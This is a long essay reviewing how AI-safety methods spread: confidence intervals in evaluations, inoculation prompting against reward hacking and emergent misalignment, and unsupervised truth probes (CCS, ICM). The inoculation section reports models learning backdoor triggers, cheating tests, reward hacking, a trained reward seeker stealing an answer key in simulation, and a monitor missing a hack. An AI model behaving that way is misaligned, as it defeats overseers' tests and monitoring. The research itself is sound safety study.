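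A bar of one standard error each way contains the true value only about 68% of the time. Readers tend to check whether two bars overlap, but the right conclusion depends on whether the bars show one standard error or a 95% interval. If two equally precise scores from separate tests have one-standard-error bars that just touch, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If their 95% intervals just touch, the figure is 0.6%. Readers can't tell which figure applies unless the bars are labeled.

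Nobody seems to have counted how many system cards give confidence intervals for safety tests. The closest thing is a comparison of three by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. They chose detailed reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included results from a version of the same test of practical virology knowledge. Only Google's gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human expert scores that the other two included.

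A reader needs both expert scores and error bars to judge whether a model has reached expert level. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Anthropic's report included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. A score near 50% on a test of that size has a 95% interval of about 17 percentage points either way.

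Some recent safety work does much better. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 95% intervals for its chemical, biological and behavioural tests, calculated by resampling both the questions and the model's answers, which covers both of Miller's sources of noise. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a study of how groups of AI agents behave, uses separate methods for averages, rates and worst cases, including Wilson's interval for the rates. Its worst-case figure is the tenth percentile of about 30 runs, so it depends on a handful of bad runs, and no interval formula can do much to correct for that.

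### Why researchers leave them out

One common explanation is that reviewers don't insist on error bars. De Wynter's survey offers some evidence for this. Language conferences require a limitations section, and the share of papers with one held steady at about 61% while the share with statistical tests fell. De Wynter attributes the difference to that requirement. The comparison is suggestive, but authors have more reason to avoid error bars. They can write a paragraph about limitations in an hour without changing the result, whereas an error bar may show that the result could be due to chance.

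A less flattering explanation is that wide intervals weaken headline claims, as when Dreadnought lost both its wins. Reports usually print the highest score in bold, and an interval often shows that several models could deserve the bold type. This creates an obvious incentive to leave out error bars, but it is hard to show that anyone has done so for that reason. Even the companies' preference for the shorter bars may be innocent, because Miller recommended printing the standard error in brackets beneath each score, as other sciences do. A company following his advice might have drawn the same number on its charts.

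Cost is the weakest excuse for leaving out error bars, because the standard error in the example above and the paired comparison each needed only one run. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) cites an estimate that running one model through HELM, a large collection of tests, costs over $10,000 at commercial prices, which is a good reason not to run it ten times. Cost does harm indirectly, by pushing people towards smaller tests, where they need error bars most and the usual formula is least reliable.

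Researchers can also reasonably complain that the experts keep correcting one another. Reporting an interval may therefore attract more criticism than leaving it out. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was a rare early example of a developer giving intervals, and Miller criticised them. He thought some were too narrow because they ignored clustering and others too wide because they used the wrong formula for fractional scores. Bowyer and colleagues then criticised the formula Miller used. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method Bowyer's team proposed for paired results gets worse above about 125 questions.

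For a simple test with a few hundred unrelated questions, these disputes are about fractions of a point, and a slightly wrong interval is much more informative than no interval. The disputes matter more when the data are messier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. An interval labelled 95% would contain the true value only about 57% to 76% of the time.

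Arawjo found that when a language model grades the answers, running statistics directly on its grades produces too many false discoveries. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the grader agreed almost perfectly with humans. Researchers often cite such agreement to justify trusting the grades. He suggests having people grade a small sample, estimating the model's bias from it and correcting the result.

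None of these explanations involves a taste for deep ideas, because people aren't choosing a deeper alternative over error bars. Wentworth's selection effect fits a little better, but in reverse. An error bar gives a visible result within seconds, but it usually shows that the author has demonstrated less than they hoped. It therefore mostly benefits the reader and embarrasses the author. The same is true of other safeguards on comparisons, such as tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method. I therefore expect error bars to spread mainly where somebody requires them or where software adds them automatically.

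### Checklists, standards and software

Authors at some conferences have to state in a checklist whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. *FrontierOR* (2026), a paper on a test of algorithm design, gives a typical answer, citing its 95% intervals and paired differences. Under the guidelines reprinted in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), authors should explain what kind of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether the bars show the standard error or the standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual results. Many of the company charts Arawjo describes would fail on the last point alone, but companies don't have to fill in a conference checklist to publish a chart or a system card.

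McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) tried to fill that gap with *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a voluntary reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. One of its 28 criteria covers uncertainty. A report gets partial credit for giving a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit if it also states the number of runs and prints the figures clearly. The team consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and tried not to ask for much more work than a rigorous test already requires. The three system cards that Reed and colleagues compared came out before the standard, so they can't show whether companies have followed it.

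The standard also shows that a company can easily satisfy such a rule with the wrong interval. Its example answer reports a score of 47.3%, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, based on ten runs. That is almost exactly the interval implied by the variation between runs given elsewhere in the document, with no allowance for the choice of questions. In Miller's example, once a model has answered each question ten times, the choice of questions accounts for five sixths of the remaining variance, so an interval that left it out would be less than half as wide as it should be. McCaslin and colleagues say they grade only how well a company reports a test, not how well it ran the test, but companies will probably copy the example answer.

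Governments have begun to ask for intervals too. Arawjo cites proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, but complains that such advice often doesn't tell people which method to use. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for running evaluations, already had a built-in function that calculated the standard error correctly when Miller checked it in September 2024.

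Newer software deals with harder cases. *evalci* (2026) describes a library that handles clustered questions and estimates how many questions a test needs. That estimate addresses a problem Card and colleagues reported in 2020, when they found that standard test sets were too small to detect many of the improvements claimed in language papers. Miller's warning four years later partly repeated theirs. The library also corrects for making many comparisons at once. Comparing every pair among eight models takes 28 tests, and at a 5% error rate, one or two on average would falsely show a difference even if all eight models were equally good.

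Arawjo's package, evalstats, takes a spreadsheet of results and chooses a statistical method based on the type of data and the number of questions. He picked the methods by simulating thousands of small tests, and the package gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. It is meant for people who would never read a paper on confidence intervals. Many of them use commercial tools such as promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, which did not report uncertainty when he checked. Neither did ChainForge, an earlier tool Arawjo helped build, whose bar charts had no error bars.

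## Inoculation prompting: adopted within weeks

Inoculation prompting requires only a line of text, and it spread much faster than error bars. Two research groups published the method in early October 2025, and by the end of November Anthropic had reported using it to train production models.

### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

Models often learn unwanted behaviour along with useful skills from their training data. A model trained on programming solutions, for instance, may learn both to write working code and to cheat on the tests. Cleaning the data is slow and may leave very little of it. In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the answers unchanged but adds to the training examples an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. The developer then omits the instruction when people use the model, which misbehaves much less than it would have after ordinary training.

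Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with the answers rewritten in capitalised Spanish, and the model then answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish too. They repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. When tested without that instruction, the new model still often used capitals but answered in English, even though every answer in its training was in Spanish. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

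The proposed explanation is that training changes a model more when the model gave the training answer a low probability. When a model chooses between two options, training pushes up the score of the option in the data by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives Spanish a probability of 0.01 after an English question, but 0.95 when the prompt includes an instruction to answer in Spanish. The push towards Spanish then falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards capitals stays about the same. The model also sees Spanish answers only after that instruction, so it can learn to speak Spanish when asked rather than in general.

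Tan and colleagues checked this by first teaching a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

### Two papers on the same day

The other paper, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), has the same main title and focuses on whether the model still learns the useful skill. In each of four cases, the researchers measured how strongly various prompts brought out the bad behaviour before training and how well the same prompts worked as inoculation.

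| Skill to learn | Behaviour to avoid | Correlation between the two measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Solving programming problems | Writing code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Giving a higher rating because a review mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Writing abusive ones | 0.69 |

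Because of these correlations, developers can test candidate prompts on the existing model and train only with the one that elicits the most bad behaviour. This rule isn't reliable, though, since it failed for a second programming model, Qwen 2, which had no training in following instructions and didn't cheat when told to.

Inoculation still worked on Qwen 2. In the hardest test, every training solution was a cheat. One problem was to find the smallest prime divisor of a number. The visible test used 10, and the "solution" returned 2 for every number. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training on these cheats. Wichers and colleagues think it learned proper syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheats. Mixtral, which already followed instructions, improved only slightly.

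They also found the method brittle. Telling a model "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made it less likely to agree with users' mistakes later, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave on request. The effect also seemed to weaken with longer training.

Tan's group worked mainly on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the general bad behaviour on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One of the datasets contained only odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune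 recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects ill intent even in this data, and that the prompt accounts for that intent.

Tan and colleagues also tried to stop a model from learning a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Half of their 12,000 code examples contained a trigger and insecure code, and the other half contained neither. The "evil assistant" line did little. Saying that the assistant was evil "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt" worked much better, even though this didn't identify the trigger. Tan and colleagues concluded that the prompt has to describe the data accurately. But Wichers and colleagues found that asking for cheating in every example worked well even when half of the solutions were honest. The two groups discussed this conflict in the comments on their joint announcement and agreed that somebody should look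 into it.

According to that announcement, also called *Inoculation prompting*, the groups learned of each other too late for a merger to make sense. They agreed to release the papers together and to use the name Tan's group had proposed, whereas most simultaneous discoveries in this field end up with two names.

Within about a week, Azarbal and colleagues had published a version for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and learns from the ones that earn high rewards. The model answers under one prompt and is then trained as if it had answered under another that is more permissive about misbehaviour. This reduced reward hacking. It wasn't a third independent discovery, since Azarbal, Gillioz and Wichers also worked on the paper by Wichers and colleagues.

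### The earlier versions

The method had been public since February 2025, as a control condition in the paper that discovered emergent misalignment. To test whether insecure code alone was enough to make a model broadly misaligned, the researchers trained another model on the same code but had the users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned, which they took as evidence that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. Two of the researchers, Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke, then worked on the October paper, which argues that the educational purpose had acted as an inoculation prompt.

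A second precursor, *Persona Vectors*, came out that summer. Runjin Chen and colleagues added a direction for an unwanted trait to a model's activations during training and removed it afterwards. They called this preventative steering, and Wichers and colleagues describe it as a variant of inoculation that changes the activations instead of the prompt. Tan and colleagues note that *Persona Vectors* also found that "preventative prompting", which is nearly the same method as inoculation prompting, could in principle work.

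The idea of tying a behaviour to a label is older still. CTRL, a 2019 language model, learned to write in different styles after different control codes, and Korbak and others used a similar approach in 2023 to separate good text from bad during pretraining. Wichers and colleagues also cite hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method that lets a robot that missed its target learn from the attempt as if it had been aiming for the place it reached. They point out that the control-token methods need a label for each example, whereas inoculation prompting can use a single description of the bad behaviour for a whole dataset.

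The October authors pointed out most of these links on the day of release, whereas the team that built the AutoGPT monitor did not cite Lanham. The links also make it debatable when the idea was first stated. The control condition was part of an experiment about intentions, and nobody was proposing it as a safety method. Preventative prompting has a better claim to being the first statement, but counting from it adds only a few months to the time before adoption.

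### Into production

In a November 2025 Anthropic paper, Monte MacDiarmid and others found that inoculation prompting greatly reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that Anthropic had used the technique in production reinforcement learning.

According to Anthropic's April 2026 risk report for its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company first checks its training tasks for ways to cheat, then monitors the model's behaviour during training. It uses inoculation prompting as a "backup mitigation" for whatever gets past both. But when Anthropic tested its monitor on known reward hacks, the monitor failed to flag one because an inoculation prompt had permitted the hack.

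Anthropic researchers still recommended the method later that year. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large model on 80 production tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, the model then attacked outside computers to steal an answer key. They expect any laboratory to miss some reward hacking, and list inoculation prompting among the general techniques for limiting the damage.

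ICLR, a large machine learning conference, accepted *Inoculation Prompting*, the paper by Tan and colleagues, for 2026. At least in this case, proposing a one-line method didn't prevent acceptance. The title on the conference page is slightly more modest than the original. The claim that eliciting traits in training "can suppress them" later was changed to "can reduce trait expression".

The public evidence of routine use comes mainly from Anthropic, which had ties to the research. Wichers and Ebtekar did their work in its fellowship programme, and two of their co-authors, Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks, were on its staff. Anthropic's use therefore only just counts as uptake by people other than the authors.

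### Why it was quick

Inoculation prompting spread quickly partly because it is easy to try. A researcher who already has the training data can add the line in minutes and see the result after one short training run, which isn't possible with data filtering. But linear probes and error bars are at least as easy to try, and neither caught on this quickly.

Closeness to a laboratory can't be the whole explanation either, because Lanham also worked on chain-of-thought monitoring at Anthropic, and that took more than two years to catch on. The difference is that in 2022 there was hardly any misbehaviour for a monitor to find. By May 2025, Anthropic was evaluating reward hacking as a specific risk in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the October papers offered a remedy for a problem the company already had. Anthropic could also keep its other safeguards and adopt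 the remedy by adding a line to the prompt.

The result was also surprising, whereas adding error bars seldom produces a surprise that researchers welcome. Telling a model to be evil so that it turns out good makes a memorable title, and the word "inoculation" explains the idea to people who haven't read the paper. The name and the surprise probably helped the technique spread among researchers. They are less likely to have made much difference to the engineers training Claude, who could measure whether it worked.

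This fast adoption is close to what Wentworth's selection effect predicts, since the method gave people a visible and welcome result almost at once. It is harder to explain if researchers prefer deep ideas, because nobody minded how shallow this one was. The surprise partly resolves that difficulty, since a very simple method can still feel like a discovery.

### How much comes from having any unusual prompt?

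The most substantial criticism came four months after the papers, from two of Tan's co-authors. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026), they argue that any fixed line that appears throughout the training data can become a cue. The model may tie everything it learns, good and bad, to that line, and show less of it all when the line is removed. Someone who measured only the bad behaviour would conclude that the inoculation had worked.

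They tested this in seven setups taken from or modelled on the two papers, using irrelevant lines such as a fact about which way Venus spins. In most setups with a clear result, irrelevant lines weakened at least some of the traits the model was learning. Real inoculation prompts often weakened the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. In the Spanish example, irrelevant lines instead made both traits carry over better to new questions.

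If a fixed cue is the problem, varying the wording should help. Riché and Warncke rewrote the inoculation prompts in up to thousands of ways. This often restored the wanted trait, but it usually brought back some of the unwanted one too, and in the insecure-code setup it removed the benefit of inoculation altogether. They conclude that genuine inoculation causes most of the effect when the method works well, but that part of the measured effect comes from the cue. They couldn't determine how large that part is. They used weaker models and mostly ran each condition once, and their attempt to repeat Wichers's programming experiment was inconclusive.

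The original papers already contained a partial answer. Wichers and colleagues tried unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, and these did much worse than asking for the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that closely resembled one of their working prompts but didn't mention the flaw in the code, and it didn't prevent emergent misalignment. So the meaning of the prompt matters. Neither control rules out that a cue adds to the effect, or that it keeps the model from learning some of what it was supposed to learn.

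A user might also reproduce a cue by accident. Dubiński and colleagues, who include Tan, trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of those answers, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the line, seven of the ten gave that answer at most 1% of the time, but restoring the line raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often produced the answer.

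They also revisited the control condition from February 2025. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version still seemed aligned on the usual questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question was framed as class material. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. For GPT-4.1, at least, the first inoculated model had a problem that the original paper missed. Tan and colleagues had seen signs of it in October 2025, when they found that some system prompts still brought out misalignment in inoculated models.

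These experiments mostly used answers written by another model, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own. Dubiński and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions. When tested with the exact inoculation prompt, it was misaligned 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers, and similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's use of the method, though training on its own answers didn't help one of the other models they tested.

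Later extensions have had the same problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the method to an earlier stage of training and uses an invented word as the cue. Misalignment on one set of questions was 21% by default, but rose to 51% when a prompt contained the word "quarantine". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts are most likely to bring a behaviour back when they put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. The wording of a prompt predicts this less well, which makes the dangerous prompts hard to list in advance.

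Sometimes the method doesn't work. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to elicit any, perhaps because the model refused. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (2026) describes a dataset of realistic reward hacks on which none of the author's prompts gave a clean improvement. The author had hoped to include that dataset in the inoculation prompting paper, so readers in October saw somewhat more favorable results than they would have with it included.

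Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), a group that includes both Riché and Tan, propose the most promising repair so far in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They set aside a small share of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. They pair these with varied ordinary prompts, repeat them often during training, and inoculate the rest of the data. In six setups, the clean examples made up 5% of the data but, with repetition, a quarter of what the model saw in training. The models showed less of the unwanted behaviour than with the standard method and kept more of the wanted one. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts helped less.

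*Inoculate Everything*, a proposal to add explanatory text to all pretraining and reinforcement learning data, had appeared a few days earlier. Its author thinks it has a lot in common with inoculation prompting, since both tell the model more about each example. Nobody has yet tested the larger proposal.

The repair brings back some of the work that inoculation was meant to avoid. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues let bad examples into the clean set, leakage rose substantially, while inoculating a good example by mistake did little harm. A developer therefore has to find a small set of examples that they are quite sure are clean.

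## Contrast-consistent search: adopted quickly, then found limited

Inoculation prompting still worked when critics tested it, though less cleanly than people first thought. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced nearly three years earlier, was a bigger disappointment. CCS uses a linear probe to look for truth in a model's activations without labelled examples. Researchers quickly became excited about it, but a year later a team that had been keen to use it concluded that it probably wouldn't help directly.

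### Truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) addresses the concern that language models may learn to produce falsehoods. A model trained to imitate people will copy their mistakes, and one trained to get high ratings from people may learn to make errors the raters can't spot. An ordinary probe doesn't solve this problem because it needs labelled examples, and people can't label the statements that matter most once a model's knowledge exceeds their own.

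The researchers therefore wanted a property of truth that could replace the labels, and they chose negation. If "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is the wrong one.

CCS takes a set of yes-no questions and writes each one out with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both versions, and the researcher records the activations. The next step is to subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last. The probe then turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average over all questions of

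(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. If the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything is perfectly consistent, so its first term is 0, but its second term is 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. With 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is yes.

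A probe with true and false swapped is just as consistent, so the loss can't be used to tell which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues outlined a way to decide this without labels, but in their evaluation they used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy on the test set. This gives CCS a small advantage, since even random guessing would average about 52% on 400 test questions under this rule.

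### Four points and a lot of excitement

The researchers tested CCS with six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included nine of the datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly, with its yes and no answers balanced | 67.2% |
| Principal component analysis on the same pairs | 70.1% |
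| CCS | 71.2% |
| Linear probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

CCS beat direct questioning by four percentage points, closing about a quarter of the gap to a probe trained with labels, and was about half as sensitive to prompt wording. A more exciting result came when the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to detect knowledge in the model even when the model's output contradicted it.

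But Burns and colleagues noted in a footnote that the model behaved much the same when the earlier questions had correct answers, so the prefix may have hurt accuracy only because it was unfamiliar. They also acknowledged that they had not tried CCS on a model that was actively lying.

The alignment community welcomed the paper warmly all the same. OpenAI's alignment team was enthusiastic, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who rarely praises alignment research, called it "Very Dignified Work!" ICLR 2023 accepted the paper, by Burns and colleagues, as a poster. Later that year, Leong put CCS first in his list of the field's simple successes, though he conceded in a footnote that it did less well than people had hoped.

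One forum reader suggested three reasons for the excitement. The paper appeared soon after a much-discussed report on eliciting latent knowledge, it studied the inside of models when that was most fashionable, and it put "truth" into a formula. The last reason deserves attention because the formula contributed little to the result. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the direction along which data vary most. Applied to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, it achieved almost three of the four points without any rule about consistency.

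Burns told forum readers that a version based on principal components came first, after a period with no results. He replaced it partly because it was less reliable and partly because he came to think clustering was the wrong way to look at the problem. People mostly remembered the later version, which had a logical explanation.

### Why "banana" satisfies the formula

The most thorough criticism was *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, December 2023), which proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other way of sorting the questions into two groups.

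A probe can reach the lowest possible loss, 0, by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, regardless of the correct answer. Such a probe answers "yes" (p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0) to every question with a z in it and "no" (p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1) to all the others. The loss is 0 in both cases because the probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0.

The proof works because the loss is calculated separately for each pair. It is zero whenever one number in each pair is 0 and the other is 1, regardless of which answer is correct. Ten questions therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers with zero loss, only one of which is entirely correct.

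A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues added a second proof, which shows that you can make any trained probe give whatever answers you like, without changing the loss, by replacing p with 1 − p in both halves of some pairs. For this they had to correct the original formula, whose second term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. For example, changing 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer but also lowers the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02. With the corrected formula, both pairs have a loss of 0.02.

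This shows that bad probes with a perfect score exist, but not that training will find one. The restriction to linear probes rules out most sets of answers only when there are far more questions than numbers in each activation. Activations usually contain a thousand numbers or more, so with ten questions a linear probe could produce nearly all of the 1,024 sets. CCS could still work if truth were the most prominent direction left. That depends on the model and the data, so the researchers ran experiments.

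In the first experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and gave them to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. CCS did well on the original reviews, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when the words were added, and many of the trained probes sorted the reviews perfectly by which word they ended with.

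Both versions of a review ended in the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same probability and break the consistency rule. The probe has to detect a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Chinchilla evidently represents that combination more prominently than whether the review is positive, which is odd given that the combination is useless.

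Real data don't have "Banana" added at the end, so the next experiment added an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and included her judgment of the review's sentiment, which was randomly set to positive or negative. CCS learned to predict Alice's judgment instead of the actual sentiment. The researchers admit that the probe may only have checked whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer, which would not involve representing her beliefs. In a third experiment, the prompt showed an anti-capitalist Alice who answered wrongly whenever a text was about a company. She gave no answer to the final question, but almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

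Part of the original case still holds. A probe trained with labels did well throughout, so the right answers were still in the activations. Models trained to follow instructions were less affected by the distraction, and one showed a clear effect only when Alice's opinion was stated five times. Farquhar and colleagues think that pairing opposite answers may remain a useful way to study models.

The deeper disagreement is about whether better consistency rules could fix the method. Burns had argued that only a few features would behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so more rules of logic would not exclude them. Burns also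 proposed separating a model's beliefs from a simulated human's by asking questions so hard that the human would answer "I don't know". A reader objected that people are often confidently wrong, and that those are the cases where we most want to know what the model believes.

In *Discussion* (2023), a forum post about the paper, the team said they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with alignment, and 70% confident that the same was true of consistency-based methods in general.

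### Easy to praise, easy to test

Other researchers tested and extended CCS, but the field did not fully adopt it. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) adapted it from true-or-false questions to rankings, and *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) tried other training objectives. There is no sign that anyone relied on it to check a model in use, so the early enthusiasm mainly took up research time. But one forum reader thought the misunderstandings had lasted longer than usual because the ideas behind CCS were good enough to keep people interested.

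Researchers were also quick to question CCS. A forum post expressing reservations appeared in the same month as the paper. In March 2023, Fabien Roger built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy, so CCS had not found a unique "truth direction". In May, Scott Emmons pointed out that, by the paper's own figures, the consistency rule added little. For sparse autoencoders, by contrast, about a year and a half passed between the first promising results and the large comparisons with linear probes.

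The difference probably comes from the simplicity of CCS. Trying it takes only a few hundred questions and a small probe, and Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 copies in each experiment. The claim was also precise enough to disprove with a few lines of algebra. When an idea fits in one sentence, people can form an opinion of it before they read the results, and CCS shows that this opinion can be too favorable. But because the idea was so simple, its supporters also had little room to explain away a failure. A vague claim that a large system "tends to" find truth would be much harder to refute.

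Both explanations given at the start fit the spread of CCS. It produced a visible result with little effort, as Wentworth's selection effect requires, and it also sounded profound. The comparison with principal component analysis slightly favours the second explanation. The two methods appeared in the same paper, had nearly the same accuracy and took about the same effort, but CCS, which came with a theory of truth, got the attention.

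Later attempts to fix the method made it more complicated. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the activations into clusters and then normalises each cluster separately to try to remove distractions such as Alice. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that directions that seem to represent truth depend on the surrounding context, so a probe may measure something less fixed than its name implies.

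### Labels that predict one another

In June 2025 Burns returned to the problem with a larger group, mostly at Anthropic, that included Roger. Their paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025), introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which has the same purpose as CCS but searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations.

Suppose the model has to label four statements as true or false:

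- lying is more harmless than honesty
- honesty is more harmless than lying
- cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code
- writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests

ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model the other three, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. The score for the whole set is

U = α × (sum of the log-probabilities) − (number of contradictions),

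where α sets the balance between the two parts. With invented numbers, if the model gives each hidden label a probability of 0.9, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If another set of labels makes less sense to it and the probabilities are 0.6, the sum is −2.04. The labels false, true, false, true should do well, because they all follow from one idea of harmlessness.

Real datasets have too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, fixing any contradictions it creates. It keeps changes that raise the score. Early in the search, it also sometimes keeps changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck. Researchers can then train the model on the finished labels.

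ICM does answer the proof about CCS. CCS scores each pair separately, so an arbitrary mixture of labels gets a perfect score. The same mixture scores badly in ICM because every label depends on the others. But labels that track the words "Banana" and "Shed" form a pattern. A model that has seen enough of them could presumably predict the rest, and ICM would then, like CCS, select whichever pattern is most obvious to the model.

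On ordinary tests the results were remarkably good:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on human or reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The first two figures in the last column come from correct reference labels and the third from crowdworkers. With ICM, a model also correctly identified which of two blog posts was by a man about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues write that the results looked too good to be true. They repeated the experiments with the true labels deleted from the file, and one co-author separately replicated the findings using different code.

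"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" then tested ICM in a setting closer to a product. An untuned version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and those labels were used to train an assistant. On average, it matched an assistant trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Another Anthropic model did the scoring, so this is weaker evidence than a test with known answers.

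The team also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and didn't tell the model. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun. A method of this kind can bring out a concept the model already has, but it can't teach the model someone's private preferences.

Other groups have started to use ICM. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applied it to three sets of moral questions. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used it to predict how people in different countries would answer surveys, and then had a person supply the four answers the model was least sure of. This helped a lot in the three countries where ICM had done worst, especially Nigeria, where accuracy rose by 33%. A few well-chosen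 labels may therefore fix some of the failures with little effort, though the method would no longer be fully unsupervised.

### Simpler baselines and harder tests

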